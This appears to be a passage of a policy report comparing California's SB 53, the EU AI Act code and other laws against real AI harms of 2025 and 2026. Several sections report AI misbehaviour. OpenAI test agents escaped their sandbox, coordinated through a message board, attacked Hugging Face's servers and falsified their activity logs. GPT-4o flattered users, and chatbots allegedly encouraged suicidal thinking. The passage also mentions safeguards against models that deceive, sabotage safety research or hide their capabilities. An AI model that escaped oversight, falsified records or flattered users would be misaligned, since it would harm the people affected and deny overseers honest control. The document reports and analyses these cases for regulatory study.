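Thresholds also differ. In METR's August template, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it can solve, half the time, problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. The threshold for chemical and biological weapons refers to more than 100 deaths, twice the number that SB 53 adopted the following month, and leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. For harmful manipulation, the template has only a note that the developer should define something measurable. METR does not present these as recommendations, and a company may well choose others. Developers that share a list of domains may therefore still apply different thresholds, just as the Digital Services Act reports used different severity scales.

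### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerned cybersecurity, a domain that the act names. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, the release would be a breach of SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

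OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. It also said that, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy, but that OpenAI had no definitive way to measure it.

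The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work, so OpenAI could not prove that the newer model lacked this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found the same documents unambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, because safeguards against a model acting on its own are most useful when it can do so for a while. But OpenAI wrote the sentence and could have corrected it before the release. A company is only loosely bound by its promises if it may decide what they mean afterwards, in a report published with the product.

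The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no decision on the complaint appears to be public as of December 2026. In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This allegation should be easier to settle because it depends mainly on whether a document exists.

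Nobody in the first dispute doubted that cyber risk was on California's list. Because the list settled that question, the dispute was about the safeguards, which the law lets the company word itself.

### How detailed should a framework be?

Carnegie's report on putting SB 53 into practice, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It describes the act as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify what they claim. (Two contributors have since joined AI companies: Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI.)

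The Codex dispute shows that an official can't verify a company's promise until it is clear what the company promised. One more sentence, stating whether high cyber risk alone was enough to require the safeguards, would have removed most of the disagreement. Detail about the conditions that trigger a safeguard takes little effort to write and is unlikely to go out of date. Test methods are more likely to become outdated, and a company that commits to a particular test may have to keep using it after it no longer suits the company's models.

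SB 53 also gives companies a reason to stay vague. A company faces a much greater risk of a penalty for breaking a specific promise than for never making one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, similarly called the act's floor low because a company basically adopts a plan of its choice and must then be honest about it. California could reduce this incentive by requiring a minimum level of detail for each listed domain. The short list would make this easier, because officials would have to write these requirements for only a few kinds of risk.

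### California turns to older law

SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Wiener has called this omission a mistake. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated anyway. He subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September and said his department was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with Californian law (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

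California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleged that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit relies on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits they produced, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

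Nuisance law and the Unfair Competition Law set general standards of the kind that SB 53's drafters avoided. Neither requires the state to fit the harm into a list of AI risks, so a closed list in one statute doesn't necessarily leave a regulator powerless. The Unfair Competition Law also covers conduct that breaks other statutes, so SB 53 might still play some part. But the court will have to decide afterwards which safeguards would have been adequate, so a developer that wanted to know in advance which risks to assess would learn little from nuisance law.

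### The Commission's first requests

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their summer incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. California's disclosure rules, by contrast, did not cover OpenAI's incident.

The Commission used its new enforcement powers within weeks of receiving them in August 2026. It probably sent its first requests for information on 24 August, the date given in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the Commission had confirmed the requests to a reporter by 26 August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very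 cooperative and thinks the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

Reports also disagree about who received which questions. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, a group of that size received separate requests about copyright and training data. Mondaq's version is more plausible because few providers were supposed to face the systemic-risk duties. Mätzler reports that those providers received additional questions about Article 55.

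The Commission has not named the recipients or published the questions. None of the safety topics reported so far concerns the search for unlisted risks, so we can't tell whether the Commission asked anyone about it. Receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, and no finding against a developer appears to have followed by December 2026. Four months is too short to conclude much from that, since the Temu case took 19 months.

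The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it won't have to rely on developers' statements about their most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). As with the test purchases in the Temu case, the Commission could run its own cyber tests on a model and compare the results with the developer's report. To test for an unlisted danger such as the market crash, it would first have to identify the danger itself or hear about it from someone else.

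## Harms of 2025 and 2026 that tested the lists

Like the invented market crash, several real harms of 2025 and 2026 can be used to compare lists of risks with open-ended duties. Some people suffered psychological harm after confiding in chatbots. Users of X made sexualised images of women and children with Grok. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during their developers' tests. In each case we can ask whether developers could have foreseen the harm, whether a list named it, whether an open-ended duty covered it, and what lawmakers did afterwards.

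When a law fails to address a harm, critics tend to blame its list of risks. We can test this explanation by imagining changes to one part of the law at a time. If adding an item to the list would have brought the harm under the law, the legislators chose their domains too narrowly. If the item was already listed, or adding it would have made no difference, the cause lies elsewhere. The severity threshold may be too high, the law may not cover the model or company concerned, or the regulator may not have acted.

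### Chatbots that agreed too much

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the training that had limited flattery. Automated tests and trials with a small share of users had gone well. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured excessive agreement, and it released the update.

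The danger was foreseeable, because researchers had described this tendency in language models since at least 2022 and OpenAI's own staff had discussed it. But the company had no test whose result could have stopped the release.

In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether its chatbot had caused his death. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over months of conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility. Raine died two weeks before the April 2025 update, so the update can't have contributed to his death, although people often mention the two together.

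Causation is hard to establish in such cases because people in distress also turn to chatbots for help. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them would probably have had such thoughts without ChatGPT. But the estimate shows that OpenAI could measure the problem, and that a small change in how the model responds could affect many vulnerable people.

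SB 53 doesn't name psychological harm, and adding it to the list would not have been enough. The law's threshold for deaths and injuries is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and separate deaths over many months don't meet it. The EU code has no such numerical threshold. It lists public mental health among the examples that signatories draw upon when looking for other risks, but not among its four specified risks. Harmful manipulation, one of those four, fits poorly because the code uses the term for strategic efforts and the flattery was a mistake.

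Neither the code nor Article 55 applied in April 2025. A signatory considering the risk today could still try to drop it by arguing that it is not specific to the most advanced models, because much simpler companion apps cause the same harm. The Digital Services Act lists mental well-being in its fourth group of risks, but it covers platforms and search engines, and it is doubtful that a stand-alone chatbot is either.

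Lawmakers responded with separate statutes. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 243 on 13 October 2025, two weeks after SB 53. SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation can sue.

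Defenders of a short list can fairly cite SB 243 as an example of a legislature addressing an unlisted harm in a separate law. Its rules are specific, and a court can easily tell whether a chatbot displayed the reminder. But legislators wrote them after the deaths, to address a danger that was already notorious. The rules don't require developers to investigate what else long, intimate conversations might do to people. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests in October 2025, but no list of catastrophic risks required this, and the lawsuits were probably a bigger reason for the change.

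### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, X let users edit posted images with Grok, according to EUobserver's *Grok's illegal online content*. People began asking the chatbot to undress women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that the surge began on 31 December, after Elon Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and that X did not restrict the feature until 8 January. In nine days, Grok published at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

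This harm seems to have been foreseeable, since apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years and Grok already offered "spicy" content to adults. It also fell within the risk groups named in the Digital Services Act, which include illegal content, gender-based violence and the protection of minors.

The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January, less than four weeks after the flood began. In its announcement, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it said the risks "seem to have materialised". The investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced these risks, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report on Grok's functions before introducing them. Opening proceedings does not prejudge the outcome (Advanced Television, 2026).

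Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. The Act requires a separate assessment before a platform launches a feature as important as Grok's image editing, even if the feature comes too late for the annual reports. Grok itself had been part of X for much longer than that feature. Vergnolle also considered whether X could treat the chatbot as another company's product. She found that X's owners offer Grok in three variants and concluded that it is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it in either case.

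The reports covered child sexual abuse material. One called it a "highly adversarial area" but classified its dissemination as a "low risk item". The reports treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling children's access to the platform. A company with this view will look for children using X and may overlook adults using X to make pictures of children. A longer list of domains would hardly have helped, because the domain was already listed and X had defined the problem too narrowly.

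The EU code would have been a weaker tool. Its March 2025 draft listed abusive sexual images among the risks for consideration, but the experts never required developers to consider them. xAI, which develops Grok and had signed the safety chapter, could have made the same argument about small, cheap image generators that a chatbot developer could make about companion apps. The Commission also could not fine developers under these rules until August 2026.

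### A prohibited practice with a foreseeability test

At the time of the scandal, the AI Act dealt with deepfakes mainly through a labelling rule, and a label does little for someone shown undressed in a fake picture. Legislators responded by extending the Act's closed list of prohibited practices. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Commission's November 2025 proposal did not contain the new ban. The Council, which represents the member states, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, and Parliament included an equivalent at the same time. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

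The amended text, in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. A company may not sell or supply a system if making such images is its intended purpose. It also breaks the law if its system meets two conditions together:

1. The system's design or abilities make such images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
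2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the images reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

An image editor that undresses people whenever a user types a short request would meet the first condition. A one-off result would not, because nobody could reproduce it. Neither would a model that produces such images only after someone has substantially retrained it. Users are liable only if they use a system in order to make the material. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) adds that member states may keep a defence for medical or scientific uses of child abuse material.

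The second route puts a general standard inside a list. Legislators named the harm, but the developer must work out whether its product could foreseeably cause it and what safeguards would be adequate. A developer of a general image model therefore has to examine how people might misuse it, as under an open-ended duty, but only for two kinds of image. Draft guidelines from the Commission, open for comment until 8 January 2027, should make the standard more specific.

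The ban took effect eleven months after the flood of images began, which is quick compared with the half century that American regulators have spent on a heat rule. The speed was partly luck, because an amending law was already under negotiation when the images appeared. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, objects that legislators rushed the ban and used the wrong process, since Article 112 of the Act already provided one for reviewing prohibited practices. The procedural objection is reasonable, because a list that changes mainly after scandals will be out of date on everything else. Still, the ban is evidence against the claim that closed lists are practically impossible to amend.

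Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new provision or should have enforced the rules it had. The question is a good one for X, where the existing duty plainly covered the harm. In early December 2026 the Commission had still not finished the investigation it opened in January. Legislators had by then written and adopted a new prohibition, and it had begun to apply, before regulators decided a single case under the old duty. But the Digital Services Act's duties for large platforms don't reach a small website that exists only to undress people. Grok's own website is a harder case. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that a Wired investigation found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician there in June, five months after xAI had announced restrictions. Whether X's duties extend to that site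 depends on arguments like Vergnolle's about related systems, whereas the ban applies to the AI system wherever people use it.

A prohibition also needs someone to enforce it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but a website operator in a country without a regulator has little immediate reason to worry about it.

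The Commission used the general duty and the new ban together. On the day the ban began, the Commission sent requests under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking what they were doing to stop the banned apps from spreading and whether they had assessed the risks (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The ban should make the general duty easier to enforce, as product law did in the Temu case, because it settles which apps are illegal.

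### AI agents that broke out of their tests

The third case concerns domains that legislators had named in advance. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company was testing for cyber skills escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were leaving each other notes, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their activity logs. Mission Local describes the aim as essentially stealing the answers to the test, while METR, which investigated with another research group, thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had entered outside organisations' networks without permission.

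SB 53 and the EU code both list cyberattacks and loss of control, though not everyone had taken these risks seriously. Eight members of Congress from California called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical" in 2024, and Hugging Face described loss of control as speculative in its comments on the code's first draft.

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to a death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far too small to count as a catastrophic risk. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly.

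The state's position is most open to challenge on another kind of reportable incident, a model deceiving its developer. Mission Local writes that the reporting rules cover incidents outside an evaluation. The act's exclusion is narrower. It covers deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and OpenAI was testing cyber skills. Falsified logs look much like deception. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and officials could reasonably doubt that an attack on one company did so. A spokesperson for the office said the act was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is sensible for incidents such as stolen passwords, but it is less persuasive when hundreds of agents attack another company together.

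The single-incident rule probably made no difference here. It would matter if a developer's agents had caused $1 billion in losses over several break-ins, and nobody has reported losses anywhere near that. OpenAI's agents fell outside California's SB 53 because of the law's reporting thresholds. Using the agents internally did not exempt them, since SB 53 expressly covers risks from internal use.

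Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and the bill's text partly supports him. It would have required a developer to report, within 72 hours, an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example through a model acting autonomously without a user's request. The attack would not have needed to cause $500 million in damage to qualify. The attorney general would still have had to show that the risk had increased, but that is much easier to prove than an injury, and the standard suits events that serve as warnings.

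SB 53's duty to assess risks is more forward-looking than its duty to report incidents. An agent that can break into one company might foreseeably cause enormous damage elsewhere, so a large developer may have had to assess that danger beforehand even though the incident was too small to report. We don't know how well OpenAI assessed it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the act.

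In Europe, the difficulty was which models the law covers. The lawyer Huijts argues that the AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models or testing before release, and that the Digital Services Act has limited reach when a model isn't part of a platform's service. Signatories to the European Commission's voluntary code, however, recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They agree to run lighter tests at set points and must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. But a voluntary code can't extend the law behind it, so the Commission would find it hard to fine a company over a model the company never released. This problem doesn't arise for a model already on the market, because the Act's duties continue after release.

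*Regulating AI Agents* traces the problem to the Act's underlying, tacit assumptions that a model's risks are fairly stable and that regulators can define its limits at deployment. The Hugging Face attack happened before any deployment, and the danger came partly from the number of agents. Even thorough testing of one copy might not have revealed what hundreds would do once they could leave each other messages.

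The code handles warnings better than SB 53 does. It recognises that information about the events leading to a serious incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it before noticing the incident, so signatories accept that they need to keep track of it beforehand. After the attack, California sued OpenAI under older, general laws. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, called for a stronger SB 53, and legislators in several places began writing new bills.

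### Which part of the law was responsible?

The table sets the three cases against the three laws.

| | Chatbots and mental health | Grok images | Agents under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not on the list, and below the threshold | Not on the list, and below the threshold | On the list, but below the thresholds for reporting |
| AI Act and EU code | An example for the search, from August 2025 | Outside the four specified risks; a prohibited practice from December 2026 | Among the four, but testing before release is mostly outside the Act |
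| Digital Services Act | A named interest, but a stand-alone chatbot is probably outside the Act | In the named groups; investigation unfinished | Little reach over an internal model |

Adding a domain to SB 53's list would not have brought any of the three harms fully under the law. Psychological harm and sexual images would still have fallen below the severity threshold, and the agents' conduct was already on the list. A residual clause like SB 1047's would probably not have covered the first two either, because it applied only to harms as severe as the named ones. Extending California's law to such harms would require changing the threshold.

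The choice of domains matters more in the EU code. If the experts had made public mental health a fifth specified risk, every signatory would have had to write a scenario and test for it, however few people a single conversation can hurt. The same is true of sexual images. The short list has a real drawback in these two cases, although requiring tests for both would also have taken testers away from weapons and cyberattacks.

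Some of SB 53's gaps are not mistakes, because the law was meant to address catastrophes and other laws may handle many of the serious harms it leaves out. Its treatment of the agents is harder to defend on those grounds. A model that escapes its developer's control without hurting anyone is a warning of the kind of disaster the act is about, and a rule that applies only after an injury misses that warning. Legislators could fix this by requiring reports of incidents that increase the risk of a listed harm, without changing the list or the definition of catastrophe.

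### The harms were not new

Critics of closed lists worry most about hazards that nobody thought to name. All three cases involved known hazards that companies handled badly, so they provide almost no evidence about unknown ones.

The AI Act's open-ended duty covers only reasonably foreseeable harm, so it can improve on a closed list only for foreseeable dangers that legislators left out. There are probably many of these, and the invented market crash is one. But we have very little evidence that a legal duty makes firms find them. X had been under a broad duty for more than two years when its users began using Grok to undress people in images. It had apparently not assessed the chatbot, even though the relevant harms were on the list. X is only one company, with an unusually hostile relationship to its regulator, and others may take the duty more seriously.

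The choice of cases also limits what anyone can infer from them, since they became well known because something went wrong. If a developer ran a legally required test of whether a model could help with biological weapons, then found and fixed a problem, the public would probably never hear about it. The three cases can therefore reveal a gap in a law, but not how often its list prevents harm. A different selection, such as biased hiring software, a fraud and a failed attempt to make a nerve agent, would have made the same lists look better or worse.

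We also can't know what would have happened under another law. A duty to assess mental health risks might have led OpenAI to take its testers' unease about GPT-4o more seriously, or it might have produced only more paperwork. The agents' case is no clearer. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, but the outside investigators looked only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They had agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards worked or how it had handled the incident.

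## New York, Illinois and Congress in 2026: copying the list or adding a duty of care

By the time OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, legislators in New York and Illinois had copied California's definition of catastrophic risk. The main House bill starts from the same definition, while leading senators have discussed a general duty to take reasonable precautions.

### New York gives up its own list

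New York's legislators began with a different list. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the RAISE Act they passed in 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to come from a CBRN weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and whose conduct would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or would be soliciting or aiding such a crime.

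Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026). The amendments replaced much of the act's text with that of California's SB 53, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The definition of catastrophic risk in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now matches SB 53's, with the same three kinds of conduct, severity threshold and requirement of a single incident. A separate section excludes lost equity value.

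New York's new definition adds loss of control and roughly halves the number of people who must be at risk for it to apply. But it no longer covers arson or any other serious crime beyond murder, assault, extortion and theft, and it omits aiding a crime. The law also no longer bans unreasonably risky releases. Large developers now have to publish a safety framework and follow it.

The new office that administers the act is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department's staff are therefore unusually well placed to recognise a danger like the hypothetical market crash, but the definition doesn't cover one. The office can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. It could perhaps use them to explain what "material" means, but a rule that added a fourth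 item to the closed list would be hard to defend. Starting in 2028, the office can also recommend changes to the act in a yearly report.

### Illinois adds auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' Senate Bill 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the bill's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two.

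Illinois legislators added an annual independent audit, which SB 53's drafters had dropped. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements and describes any material deviations. The auditor doesn't have to look for risks outside the act's definition, so a developer could pass a thorough audit without having considered what its trading agents might do together.

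### What the federal drafts change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is the most developed attempt to turn California's definition into national law. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. In October, Anthropic circulated a private draft bill of its own. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require outside evaluators to report any "imminent enumerated risk" to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, and would let a court halt a model only for a short list of dangers. The last column of the table gives Baker Botts' summary of that list.

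| | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
| Weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon | A biological weapon |
| Cyberattacks | Carrying one out with no meaningful human oversight | Same, plus help with a cyber weapon | A cyberattack |
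| Other crimes | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight | Same | None mentioned |
| Loss of control | Evading the control of the developer or user | Same | Escaping the developer's control |

The FRONTIER Act's reference to cyber weapons closes part of a gap in SB 53, which probably doesn't cover a model's help with a cyberattack that people direct. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to assess the risk that its model writes the software for such an attack. It is less clear whether the bill covers a model that only explains how to break in, because it doesn't define a cyber weapon and instructions aren't obviously one.

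Obernolte and Trahan also replaced "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available". This widens the item to include simple help, such as one secret step that any competent chemist could follow. But once a rival has released a model that gives the same help, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available and that there is nothing to assess. If courts accepted this argument, the first company to release a dangerous model would relieve all the others of the duty to assess that danger. The bill's separate exclusion for public information, like California's, does not treat information as public if it is available only from other foundation models, but the weapons item has no such qualification.

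The FRONTIER Act's rules on incidents are a clearer improvement. The three states require a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The Act has no such condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours.

None of these changes would cover the market crash, because lawful share trading is still not on the list.

### Can an official revise the definition?

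The bill gives no official the power to revise its definition of catastrophic risk. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. The under secretary could require better tests for the listed dangers but could not add to the list. In the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors describe the rulemaking authority as "narrow."

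The under secretary could change which companies and models the act covers, but only by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. This is odd, because the under secretary must also consider advances in efficiency. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, it may make sense to lower the computing threshold.

### Broader bills in the Senate

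In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. Its definition of "adverse AI incidents" includes harm to civil liberties and competition. These items name interests to be protected, as the risk groups in the EU's Digital Services Act do, so they cover much that California's law leaves out. Such harms are also harder to test for. An evaluator can ask a model for help with a nerve agent and see how it responds, but the model's effect on competition depends on who buys it and what rival companies do.

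Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act relies more on experts. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would lead a process for testing and verifying models. The bill would also prohibit software meant to bypass safety controls. If NIST chose which risks to test for, it could add a new one without waiting for Congress, though critics would reasonably object that its officials are unelected.

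The duty of care discussed in the Senate is the least like a list of risks. In September 2026, Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating over it with Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they were considering whether to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test the companies' products. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws.

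### How a duty of care would work

If this duty applied to the developer in the market crash, share trading would not need to be on a list of risks. The secretary might read the Bank of England's warnings about correlated trading and ask what the developer had done about them. The developer could point to a simulation of many agents in one market, or to an arrangement for brokers to pause the agents when prices fell too quickly. It could also argue that the danger was too remote to justify either. The auditors could then run the simulation themselves.

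The power to request proof would help regulators because a developer would at least have to explain its precautions. In the Sturgill case, the American workplace regulator had to show what more the company should have done, and failed. But giving documents to an official is different from bearing the burden of proof in court, as British employers do. It is unclear from Reuters' account which side would bear that burden.

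Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable", and the negotiators may not have agreed on a definition. Leaving the word undefined is politically useful because senators who disagree about particular precautions can still vote for reasonable ones. A better reason to leave it undefined is that what is reasonable depends on the danger, which Congress can't work out in advance for every model.

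American judges have a well-known way of thinking about this. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. A precaution rarely removes a danger completely, so it is better to read P as how much the precaution lowers the probability. If a market simulation costs $2 million and the possible loss is $3 billion, the developer should run any simulation that lowers the chance of a crash by more than 1 in 1,500. However, nobody knows P for a disaster that has never happened.

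The FRONTIER Act also compares costs and benefits, but its standard is weaker. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $5 billion and expected catastrophic losses of $100 million, and a $1 million safeguard would halve those losses. The model would pass the FRONTIER Act's test without the safeguard, but a duty of reasonable care would require the developer to install it, because it would reduce expected losses by $50 million.

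The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected in June 2026 to duties that rest on an undefined "severe risk". This is a good objection because a developer that doesn't know which harms count as severe can't tell where its duty ends. Congress could address it without a closed list by applying the duty to any foreseeable harm that would kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, and using the term "reasonable" only to describe the precautions required. Developers would then know how severe a harm had to be, but they would still have to work out for themselves how it might happen.

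### Is the definition becoming entrenched?

The spread of California's wording looks like good evidence for the entrenchment argument. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and within ten months two more states had enacted the same definition. Neither added harmful manipulation or a residual clause, and New York gave up a list that its legislators had already passed. Each copy also makes the next change harder, because developers and auditors build their procedures around the same three items, and critics will say that a state adding a fourth is creating a patchwork.

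Federal law could then lock in the list nationwide. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits of how they manage those risks, or report incidents. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. One state can now correct a mistake in the list and others can copy the correction, but under the bill as introduced, correcting it would probably require an act of Congress.

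The effect of that clause is not certain, because most of it depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines narrowly. A state could require developers to assess the danger of a market crash and argue that this is a different kind of risk, which Congress had left to the states. On this reading, a shorter federal list leaves more room for state law. A developer would reply that Congress meant to settle the whole subject, and might well win. The bill expressly preserves general laws that don't target AI developers, so it would probably not have blocked California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI.

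New York may also have copied the list to reduce the risk of a federal challenge. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies that month to challenge "onerous" state AI laws. A law modelled on one that leading developers could already accept was a safer choice for New York than a stricter law of its own. If that was the reason, the wording reflects what was politically possible in 2026, and legislators might change it once the politics changed.

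Federal drafters have changed the definition's wording but have so far stayed within the domains California chose, as the entrenchment argument would predict. But the definition is little more than a year old. A proper test would require a case in which legislators recognised a serious danger outside the list and failed to add it because the list was already in use.

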